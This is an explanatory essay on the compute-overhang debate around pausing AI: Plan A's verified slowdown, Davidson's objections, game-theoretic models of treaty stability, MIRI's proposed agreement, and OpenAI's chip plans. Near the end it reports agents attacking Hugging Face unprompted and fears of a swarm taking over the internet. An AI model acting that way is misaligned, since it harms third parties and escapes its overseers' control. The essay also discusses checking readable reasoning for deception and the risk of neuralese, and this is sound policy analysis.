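The developer could limit the surge by resuming at its old pace, as in Gan's replay, but its rivals might not let it. In the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, the leading developer gives up some of its lead, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. By then the developer has little lead left and a strong reason to put every chip it has saved into capability research.

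## What happens to the overhang under a US-China agreement?

If rival countries agreed to slow down together, neither would have to rush when the pause ended, and the pause could last much longer than the year or so that one country could manage alone. But if both kept adding chips during the pause and the agreement then collapsed, they would have far more unused compute than a short domestic pause could create. The AI Futures Project knowingly accepts this risk in its main proposal, which would restrict software progress while letting compute grow.

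### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a detailed story about how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this approach Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, companies would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2030.

The United States and China reach their deal in 2029 and have the infrastructure to enforce it in 2030. AI improves slowly until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. Development then stops until 2040. Some commentators date the pause from the limits on software in 2030, and others from the full stop in 2035.

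Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the deal a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under it, companies in several countries keep improving their models at a controlled pace, and each government can check that the other's companies obey the rules. Developers publish "everything but the model weights", in Kokotajlo's words. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the publication rule covers the data centres that train frontier models but not those that serve customers.

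The agreement lets researchers look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and an international body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Under the agreement, the world's stock of compute grows about 5-fold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, and 1.3- to 2-fold (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) a year from 2034 to 2040.

### Why let compute grow?

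The proposal is for AI to keep improving during the slowdown, because stronger models can do more of the safety research and researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. It favors getting that improvement from chips rather than algorithms. Inspectors can count chips and guard the buildings that hold them, whereas ideas are easy to copy. A secret project can use a leaked algorithm at once, but the project still has to find the chips.

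One of the authors estimates that 38 percent of progress in capability would reach secret projects if companies published their training code and algorithms. The estimate is 7 percent if researchers instead worked in long-term isolation with almost no outside contact. The authors accept the larger leak because publication lets outside experts examine how companies train their models and lets governments compare their rules. It also makes new algorithms less profitable, since rivals can copy them.

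Extra compute also lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Current models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which people can check for signs of deception. A model might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that pass from one step to the next without becoming words. A verified deal could ban neuralese, and developers could make up for the lost efficiency with more chips.

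The extra compute a readable model needs has been called a safety tax. Suppose a readable model needs 10 times as much compute as an unreadable one to reach the same capability. A developer whose compute has grown 100-fold can use the readable design and still have the equivalent of 10 times its original compute. A developer whose compute hasn't grown would have to accept a much weaker model or use the unreadable design.

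For these reasons, one author thinks what people do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. He puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50 percent after a ten-year slowdown that relies on strict compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and much of what critics doubt is whether governments would carry out Plan A well.

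However, more compute makes inspection harder. The scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029. To rule out a secret project with a million of them, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.5 percent of the stock. If the stock grew 100-fold, they would have to account for all but 0.005 percent.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, set out the main objection in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Davidson compares the intelligence explosion to a fire that people have stopped outside a city. While they study it, they fill the city with wooden structures, so if the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have at the start.

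He starts with the scenario's growth rates. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for three years, which makes it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. It grows at that rate for one more year and then by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for six years, which multiplies it by roughly 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5⁴) in 2040.

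Compute matters more in this estimate than in Gan's takeoff model, where the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030.

| | Start of 2033 | Start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with 2030 | 100× | 10,000× |
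| Duration if each tenfold increase brings a 5-fold speed-up | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Duration if speed rises with the square root of compute | 5 weeks | 4 days |

Growth after 2034 is also uncertain. The scenario puts it at 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and across that range the 5-fold rule gives a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600 times by 2040.

The shortest durations are hard to believe, because chips can't shorten every step of research. If an experiment takes a week, the next experiment that depends on its result has to wait a week. If steps like this make up 5 percent of the original year, or about 18 days, the explosion would take about 19 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. That would still give a government very little time to notice and respond.

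Software adds to the danger. Companies have to publish the algorithms they discover, and those the Consortium then forbids add to an algorithmic overhang. A country that broke the deal could use them almost immediately.

Compute also spreads to more countries. In the scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. After 10,000-fold growth, a country with 1 percent of the total would have 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. More governments could then start a fast explosion alone, and each would have more reason to fear that another would do it first. Davidson therefore thinks the overhang makes a breakdown of the deal more likely as well as more dangerous.

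### How bad would a breakdown be?

Plan A takes this possibility seriously, and one of its authors estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or deteriorate significantly within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7 percent a year. The chance of failure would then be about 19 percent in the first three years and another 31 percent in the next seven, so most of the risk would fall when the stock of compute was already very large.

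The other main risk is a secret project. The authors' median estimate is that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and they expect an American one could divert about the same. One author estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the others to respond. He thinks the consequences would likely be slightly worse than those of the deal breaking down, but not by enough to make a secret project the larger risk overall.

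Whether Plan A is worth this danger depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. Davidson considers two extremes. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would cause human extinction with 99 percent probability, making it 100 times faster can hardly increase the risk. But perhaps the risk without a deal is only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent a software-driven explosion. In that case, 10,000 times as much compute could remove the shortage and make the explosion possible.

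A simple calculation shows the difference. Let *b* be the chance that the deal breaks down, *s* the risk of catastrophe if it lasts and *r* the risk if it breaks down. The total risk is

(1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *r*

Suppose *b* is 50 percent and *s* is 5 percent. Even if every breakdown ended in catastrophe, the total risk would be 52.5 percent, far below a 99 percent risk without a deal. If the risk without a deal is 10 percent, however, Plan A reduces it only if *r* is below 15 percent. If *r* is 60 percent, the total risk is 32.5 percent, more than three times the risk without a deal.

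The calculation may make a breakdown look worse than it would be, because the authors' 50 percent includes deals that deteriorate without collapsing into a race. An early collapse would also leave much less compute than a late one. But one of the authors agrees that the extra compute could easily make the world less safe than no slowdown would have. Plan A therefore depends on being able to get rid of the chips.

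### Destroying the chips

One proposal for handling the overhang is mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada, close to the United States. Each side's chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted authorisation messages from the other side. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres within its reach.

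The locations make it hard for either country to defend its data centres against the other. A country that expected to lose its data centres would have a reason to destroy them so that its rival couldn't take them over. The authors hope that this would remove the chips without a war. Each country also keeps a smaller reserve of compute in "cold storage", which survives if the deal breaks down. The reserves are sized to match the balance of power before the deal, so destroying the data centres is supposed to return both countries roughly to where they started.

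Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a threat of sabotage called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that aggressively tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their idea concerns competing states, whereas Plan A makes the threat part of a treaty and places the data centres so that each side can carry it out.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A country would have to detect a violation and destroy the other's chips before an intelligence explosion finished. If the explosion took only days, a delay of days could make the response too late. The country that broke the deal might also keep its new models and methods after losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

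The arrangement gets more complicated when other countries reach the frontier. If the United States could destroy only some European data centres and China only the others, neither could stop a European project alone. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy the others, even though China might have joined the project.

He worries most that governments wouldn't carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its rival to attack in return. Under this agreement, the same fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's. If China joined the race instead, both would keep their computing power.

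Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because by the 2030s chip factories and large numbers of robots could quickly replace them. The deal therefore requires the countries to make the factories and robots vulnerable too, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy in both countries. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to a decision that would cost so much more.

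The threat is also less credible coming from China than from the United States. In 2040, China would have a little more than half as much compute as the United States. After mutual destruction, it would have only a tenth as much as the United States, because the two countries' reserves match the old balance. China would therefore weaken its own position in a race by punishing the United States. The United States would lose enormously in absolute terms by punishing China, but its relative lead in compute would grow. A future leader of either country would have to be very afraid of a fast intelligence explosion to accept the economic loss.

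Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. A country considering a breach could then expect punishment even if its rival's leaders would have hesitated. But a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anybody could intervene. Governments would also have to trust AI with that decision, even though the deal exists because they don't yet trust AI.

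Even successful destruction would remove only part of the overhang. Chinese developers would know the published methods, and China would probably have access to better chip technology than before. Davidson considers this a separate objection to Plan A, because a race after a breakdown could end with China in control of superintelligence. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese control.

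### Holding hardware and advancing software

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses Plan A, governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, little new compute would have built up. Developers would also have made some of the software gains under supervision, instead of leaving them all for the explosion.

This makes the safety tax harder to accept. With a fixed stock of chips, developers could get more capability only by making better use of each one, and neuralese might be one of the easiest ways to do that. Davidson accepts that growth through compute is probably safer in this respect. But he thinks researchers will eventually have to learn how to align models that use neuralese, since the alternative is to forbid it forever. They could learn this with help from weaker models whose reasoning they can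 still read.

Software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips. He proposes better security and favouring methods that work only in very large training runs or only on the specialised hardware of approved projects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports the part about scale, because it accepts Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that scale-dependent methods were very important to past progress. If future methods are similar, a project with little compute would gain much less from a leak than an approved developer would. But governments would be relying on researchers to keep finding such improvements, which nobody can guarantee.

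One reader of the post replied to Forethought that software progress is much less predictable than growth in chips, since somebody might discover a design that learns from far less data. The same reader doubted that the two governments could agree on which research to allow. They can measure the size of a data centre, but experts may disagree in good faith about whether an algorithm is dangerous.

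Plan A doesn't avoid this problem, because its Consortium has to judge algorithms too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that publishing research might lead someone to discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the exchange of ideas as well as the use of large data centres. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but that he was open to them if governments could limit the harm. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it in secret.

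Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he prefers starting with software, partly because governments could change their minds more easily. If they found that they couldn't trust models with unreadable reasoning, they could build more data centres, though that would take time. If they started with compute and found that they couldn't enforce the deal, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that people depended on. Starting with software would let them learn more before building so much hardware.

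This argument assumes that a software advance is easier to manage than a data centre. Governments can stop building more chips, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. If slow software progress led to a dangerous method that needed little compute, building more hardware later wouldn't undo the mistake. Beginning with software leaves more options only if the Consortium can recognise dangerous methods before they spread.

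A contributor to the scenario proposed a similar variant, in which governments severely restrict the supply of compute and expect this to slow algorithmic progress too. The contributor thought it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. A delay that long would require algorithmic research to depend heavily on compute. If Barnett is right that many innovations need little compute, algorithms would keep improving and a fixed supply of chips could do more each year.

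### How long could an agreement last?

The amount of compute also affects how long countries are willing to keep an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to Gan's takeoff model, which had a single frontier. The follower is six months behind the leader and advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader's.

If the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress from copying, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without losing its lead. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

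If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, so the pause can last longer. In the model, two racing countries face an 80 percent probability of global catastrophe. A 12-month joint pause lowers it to 27 percent and a 24-month pause to 7 percent, because both countries continue their safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other. If the second country completes its takeoff too, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

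However, compute doubles every six months during the pause, and either country could use the new chips for a secret advance. If the follower started on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the advance and respond within that time, so the same monitoring becomes less effective as the pause continues.

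To find out when the agreement fails, Gan compares three outcomes for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both are back in the race. The expected value of cheating is therefore

1.0 + 2.2 × *q*

where *q* is the chance of succeeding before a discovery. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if *q* is no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. A 32 percent chance of discovery is thus enough to deter a country, even though two thirds of attempts would still succeed.

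In the model, inspectors discover secret advances at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. If discovery takes *M* months on average and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, then *q* = e^(−*w*/*M*). Deterrence requires *M* to be at most *w*/0.383. But each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, and in the example that much spending gives an average discovery time of 18 months.

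| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average discovery time that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. After that, monitoring good enough to deter a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost twice as much, they couldn't sustain the agreement even at the start. Halving the cost would extend it to 31.8 months of the 36-month pause. If both countries committed to the leader's standard of safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months.

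Plan A's full stop lasts five years, but compute also grows much more slowly during it than in Gan's example. In the example, compute grows about 9-fold by month 18.9. At Plan A's rates for 2034 to 2040, the same growth would take about 3 to 9.5 years, with 4.7 years at the middle rate. Slowing the supply of chips can therefore make an agreement last considerably longer, even if governments don't stop the supply.

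Other parts of Plan A would make an agreement end sooner. The plan gives Chinese developers access to published American methods and lets China's compute substantially catch up with that of the United States. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind. To deter the follower from advancing in secret, monitors would have to discover cheating in about 11.5 months on average, which is faster than the monitoring the countries in his model would choose. A policy meant to reassure China by making it more equal to the United States could therefore make secret advances more tempting for both countries.

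Nobody knows what governments would gain from cooperating or cheating, and Gan chose illustrative values for the outcomes. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his example, a follower that secretly advanced while the leader waited the full 36 months would overtake the leader's paused systems, but the leader would then restart and still complete the takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating than Gan assumes.

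More compute speeds up research, which shortens the time to respond. This result is more reliable than the specific figure of 18.9 months, and it supports Davidson's objection even without an intelligence explosion that lasts days. Compute that makes a later restart faster can also make countries less willing to wait for it.

### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both training and research. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely.

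The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could do smaller runs freely and keep using existing models. The upper limit is low by present standards. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about four times as much.

Governments would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities, and track new ones as factories produced them. Export controls would cover AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. These measures are meant to control how people use chips, so developers could still run permitted models on them. The total stock of chips could keep growing unless the coalition also limited production.

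The agreement would therefore create a compute overhang immediately. The largest training runs have already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could train with at least 10 times the permitted amount on the chips they have. Over decades, better hardware could make the gap enormous. But the agreement has no fixed end date, and a restart would be dangerous mainly if the coalition collapsed or ended the cap too quickly.

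MIRI's agreement would limit the algorithmic overhang by restricting research. The coalition would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Under Plan A, researchers publish new algorithms that companies are forbidden to use. If both agreements collapsed after ten years, developers under Plan A could start with a large collection of known methods, while developers under MIRI's agreement would first have to discover many of those methods.

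AI could still find those methods quickly, which is the backfire model's argument against a research pause. But MIRI's agreement is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so developers wouldn't have AIs that could do this research well on the first day of a breakdown. Plan A allows AI to reach the level of top human experts before the full stop, so its chips would be much more dangerous in a breakdown. Developers could immediately use them to run AI researchers.

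Scher and colleagues recognise that the cap may become less effective, because better algorithms and data let developers build stronger models with the same compute. A model at the limit could be much more capable by the time governments adopted the agreement. They would let the coalition change the limits later. They expect a pause by the US alone to last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the US and China alone to last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

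They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. One author of Plan A thinks a complete halt would be worse, because it would have the same 50 percent chance of breaking down within ten years and people would have accomplished less by then. Another reader of *AI 2040* proposed making a restart harder by dismantling chip factories, their suppliers, and many existing chips. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a decisive advantage if nobody else had many.

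## Is the overhang argument an excuse for racing?

OpenAI, which made the overhang argument famous, also makes money by moving fast. Critics say the argument is unsound, that people use it without giving numbers, and that those who use it don't act as if they believed it. Each of these criticisms needs its own evidence, because whether people are sincere in making an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound.

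### What the word "overhang" is used to claim

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* complains that people who object to a pause because of an overhang often don't make clear what they are claiming. Its author had come across four versions:

- A pause would do more harm than good.
- A pause would help less than a simple estimate suggests.
- Campaigning for a pause would cause a harmful public reaction.
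- The effort of arranging a pause would achieve more elsewhere.

An overhang can make a pause less useful without making it harmful. In Gan's model, for example, catch-up growth cancels more than half of the delay from an early 12-month pause, but the pause still slightly lowers the risk.

The post argues that a pause does harm only if two further claims are true. The first is that most progress in alignment must come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound after the pause would be so fast that, at any given level of capability, researchers would know less than they would have known without the pause. The post leaves the first claim open and disputes the second.

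### More time now against a jump later

The direct effect of a pause is to give people more time. A jump afterwards is a second-order effect, because it depends on how companies, investors and researchers respond. The post argues that second-order effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but that we should assume they don't until somebody has examined the details.

The post illustrates the case against a pause with a capability scale. Without a pause, AI gains one point per time step and reaches level 10 after 10 steps. With a pause, it stays at 0 until step 9 and then gains all 10 points in a single step. AI reaches level 10 at the same time in both cases, but with the pause, researchers have hardly any time to study the intermediate models.

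This comparison assumes a complete and almost instant catch-up. The table shows how the result changes if progress is slower after the same nine-step pause.

| Points gained per step after the pause | Steps from level 0 to 10 | Level 10 reached at step | Climbing steps lost | The pause does harm if a climbing step is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 0 | No value is high enough |
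| 2 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 1.8 waiting steps |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 1.1 waiting steps |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 waiting step |

If progress only doubles in speed after the pause, people gain nine steps of waiting and lose five steps of climbing. Someone who thinks both kinds of time are about equally valuable should favour the pause. But some safety researchers think work done shortly before a catastrophe is worth more than ten times as much as most of the work so far. If all of the climb were that valuable, even a small rebound would make the pause harmful, so the presumption in favour of the direct effect is weaker than the post suggests.

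The post replies that people who value late time so highly usually expect the final stage to last only a couple of years even without a pause, so a rebound can take away only part of that time. It would take away much of it only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The author considers this unlikely because the pause would also have slowed investment in chips and research, and because many projects consist of steps that must be done in order.

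Gan's figures only partly support this reply. After a 12-month pause at the start, takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, so researchers gain 12 months before takeoff and lose 6.8 months during it. By this measure, they lose on balance if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months before it. But Gan assumes compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The loss would be smaller if companies cut their orders, as the post's author expects.

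If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before a pause ended, the pause also gives people extra time, however fast developers catch up afterward. Suppose it would have arrived in one year and governments impose a three-year pause that holds. Even if developers build it on the first day after the pause, people have had two extra years. If it would have arrived in ten years and developers catch up immediately after the pause, it still arrives in ten years and people gain no time. The benefit people can expect from a pause therefore depends heavily on how soon they expect superintelligence.

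Katja Grace of AI Impacts considered three similar reasons to move quickly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), two months before OpenAI's statement. One is that using new inputs as soon as they exist might make progress smoother, so that no group can suddenly get far ahead. The other two are the familiar claims that safety research is more effective later and that moving fast now leaves less room for later progress.

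Grace found all three plausible but thought they "could basically all go either way", and knew of no decisive analysis of any of them. The benefit of delay seemed less speculative. An extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, so the delay would matter even if people used only a tiny part of that time well. Political relations and public opinion can also change a lot in a year.

Grace concluded that people should be wary of a plan that is good only if one specific model of the world is right and terrible if it is wrong. The less they have thought about it, the more they should choose what is good under many models, and Grace thought that slowing down dangerous technology probably qualifies. Belrose wouldn't accept this, since Belrose sees a government moratorium as the risky intervention. Grace's rule can't settle which option is the cautious one, but it is a reason not to speed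 up based on a brief, untested argument.

### Arguments without numbers

OpenAI made its 2023 argument briefly, without estimating the size of the overhang, how it grows with delay, or how much it would speed up takeoff. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the argument applies to a three-month pause or only to a twenty-year one.

Grace suspected that people tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. Some people reason that if AI can't be delayed forever, it can't be delayed in any way that matters. People can make the same mistake by going from "developers would catch up somewhat" to "developers would catch up completely", although the table above shows how different the consequences are.

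One reader replied to the post with an estimate of 64 times as much compute after three years, multiplied by another 64 for better algorithms and 8 for higher spending, for a total jump of about 32,000-fold. With the 2.5-year doubling time for hardware that Belrose used and the same growth in spending, compute grows about 18-fold over the same period. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year and developers can't use any of the gains until the pause ends, the jump is about 500-fold.

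One could call all three results a large overhang, but they differ by a factor of almost 2,000. The reader's estimate was still more useful than a warning without figures, because other people could see which assumptions made it so high.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject both the argument and the motives of the company that adopted it.

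They begin with the hope that the first very capable AI will need nearly all the world's compute, so that nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies. They think intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which progress becomes much faster. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might still discover better algorithms and chip designs, which might soon let a thousand AIs think thousands of times faster than people. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person needs only about 100 watts, so they think AI could become much more efficient.

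Their precedent is the change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence, which was gradual but quick by evolutionary standards. Industrialisation was faster still, and other animals couldn't adapt to it. These examples show that gradual change can still be too fast for those living through it, but not how quickly AI could improve its own software. The estimates by Cunningham, Tadepalli and their colleagues leave open whether such progress would sustain itself.

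Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that building AI sooner helps to solve alignment. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and nobody knows how to train one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "practically a non sequitur" to conclude from this problem that development should go faster.

That objection is too strong as a reply to Altman or Belrose, who argue that researchers learn more from better models. Faster development does at least produce better models. The objection works better against the assumption that researchers could learn enough in the time available. Soares argued earlier that alignment needs a long series of steps, each building on the last, and having more models to study wouldn't shorten the series much.

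They argue that Altman used the overhang as an "excuse" in 2023 for OpenAI to go as fast as possible, and that his later rush to build far more computing hardware showed the excuse was hollow. They regard this as typical of AI executives, who they say will adopt any argument for racing that people might believe. They advise judging such arguments on their merits and giving them no extra weight just because an executive makes them.

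Altman's proposal included some restraints, so "as fast as possible" doesn't quite describe it. The 2023 statement discussed limits on training compute and said that independent reviewers might need to examine a project before training begins. OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. But these restraints were planned for later, and the hardware came before them.

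### OpenAI's plans for chips

In February 2024, a year after the statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published the next day, predicted that he wouldn't get that much. But even 1 percent of it would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment, according to the post.

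The post argues that cheaper compute speeds up AI without helping anyone understand it and increases the overhang that Altman had said he feared. It ends by inviting him to say whether he had changed his mind. Altman told critics of the plan that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it would fail, according to *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024).

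OpenAI's later plans were also enormous. In August 2025 Altman said the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to Roytburg's (2025) *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. The company made deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity. *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*, a news story that Daniel Nenni reposted on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, gives Citi's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt and a total of $1.3 trillion.

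OpenAI has given investors smaller figures. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, which credits the Wall Street Journal, gives a later projection of about $750 billion through 2030. The projections may not cover the same years or costs, so the changes between them are hard to interpret.

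Altman still wants to make compute much cheaper. In an October 2026 podcast, he said that data centres could soon reproduce themselves, with AI directing the robots that build them. The robots would also work in factories making chips, turbines and solar panels. He put the cost of building and running a gigawatt of capacity for five years at $70 billion and said $20 billion would be far more attractive, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

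Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. At $70 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $840 billion, which would pay for 42 gigawatts if the price were $20 billion per gigawatt.

### Do more chips contradict the 2023 argument?

Altman expected a short timeline to leave less of a compute overhang. A developer can shorten the timeline with better methods or more chips, but only better methods clearly reduce the overhang.

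Suppose AGI would need 1,000 times a developer's present compute with today's methods, and that better methods cut this requirement to a third every year. If the developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, AGI arrives after about 3.7 years. If it grows 4-fold a year, AGI arrives after about 2.8 years, and the developer then has 2.6 times as many chips as in the slower case. But its methods are less advanced. If better methods reduce the compute needed to run a model by the same factor as the compute needed to train it, each copy of the AGI needs 2.6 times as much compute as in the slower case, so the developer can run the same number of copies on the first day in both cases.

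In this example, buying chips faster leaves the starting population of AIs the same size. The charge that Altman was increasing the overhang is therefore partly wrong, but his argument needed the population to be smaller. Takeoff would probably be faster, because the chip supply would still be growing more quickly and the AI would have more software improvements left to find. People would also lose about 11 months of preparation.

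One reader of the post about Altman's chip plans, who works on AI chips, argued in defence that if developers enlarge their models as the hardware arrives, they get feedback at every step and may discover dangers before the hardware can support superintelligence. This is a reason to use chips promptly, but not to speed up chip production.

### The companies' turn to pacing

In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for tools to help the world "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories didn't want a pause, but that their companies wanted the option of slowing down later with support from a third party. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, arguing that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. The company reported the same day that its AI agents did 3.1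 workdays of work for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

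Pacing in his sense doesn't stop training. Companies would take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law may forbid it.
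3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls present models an "almost endless gold mine" for research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The researchers Alexander consulted in 2023 would have disagreed with him about that year, since most already had more to study than they could manage.

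Altman replied on the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. India.com's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) includes the full post. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that Altman later explained "pacing" as developing AI more slowly than possible, but not stopping, because monitoring and evaluations take time and resources.

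OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that a project is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that competition was no excuse for letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring, and that companies needn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules.

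Agreeing on how to pace has been harder than agreeing to do it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. On the podcast, he accepted that individual models might eventually need limits on their capabilities, and said teams of models slightly above human level might be preferable to one extremely intelligent system. A policy that limits what a model can do while making compute several times cheaper could create a large overhang, because developers could train much stronger models on the cheap chips if the limit later failed.

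### Does it matter who makes the argument?

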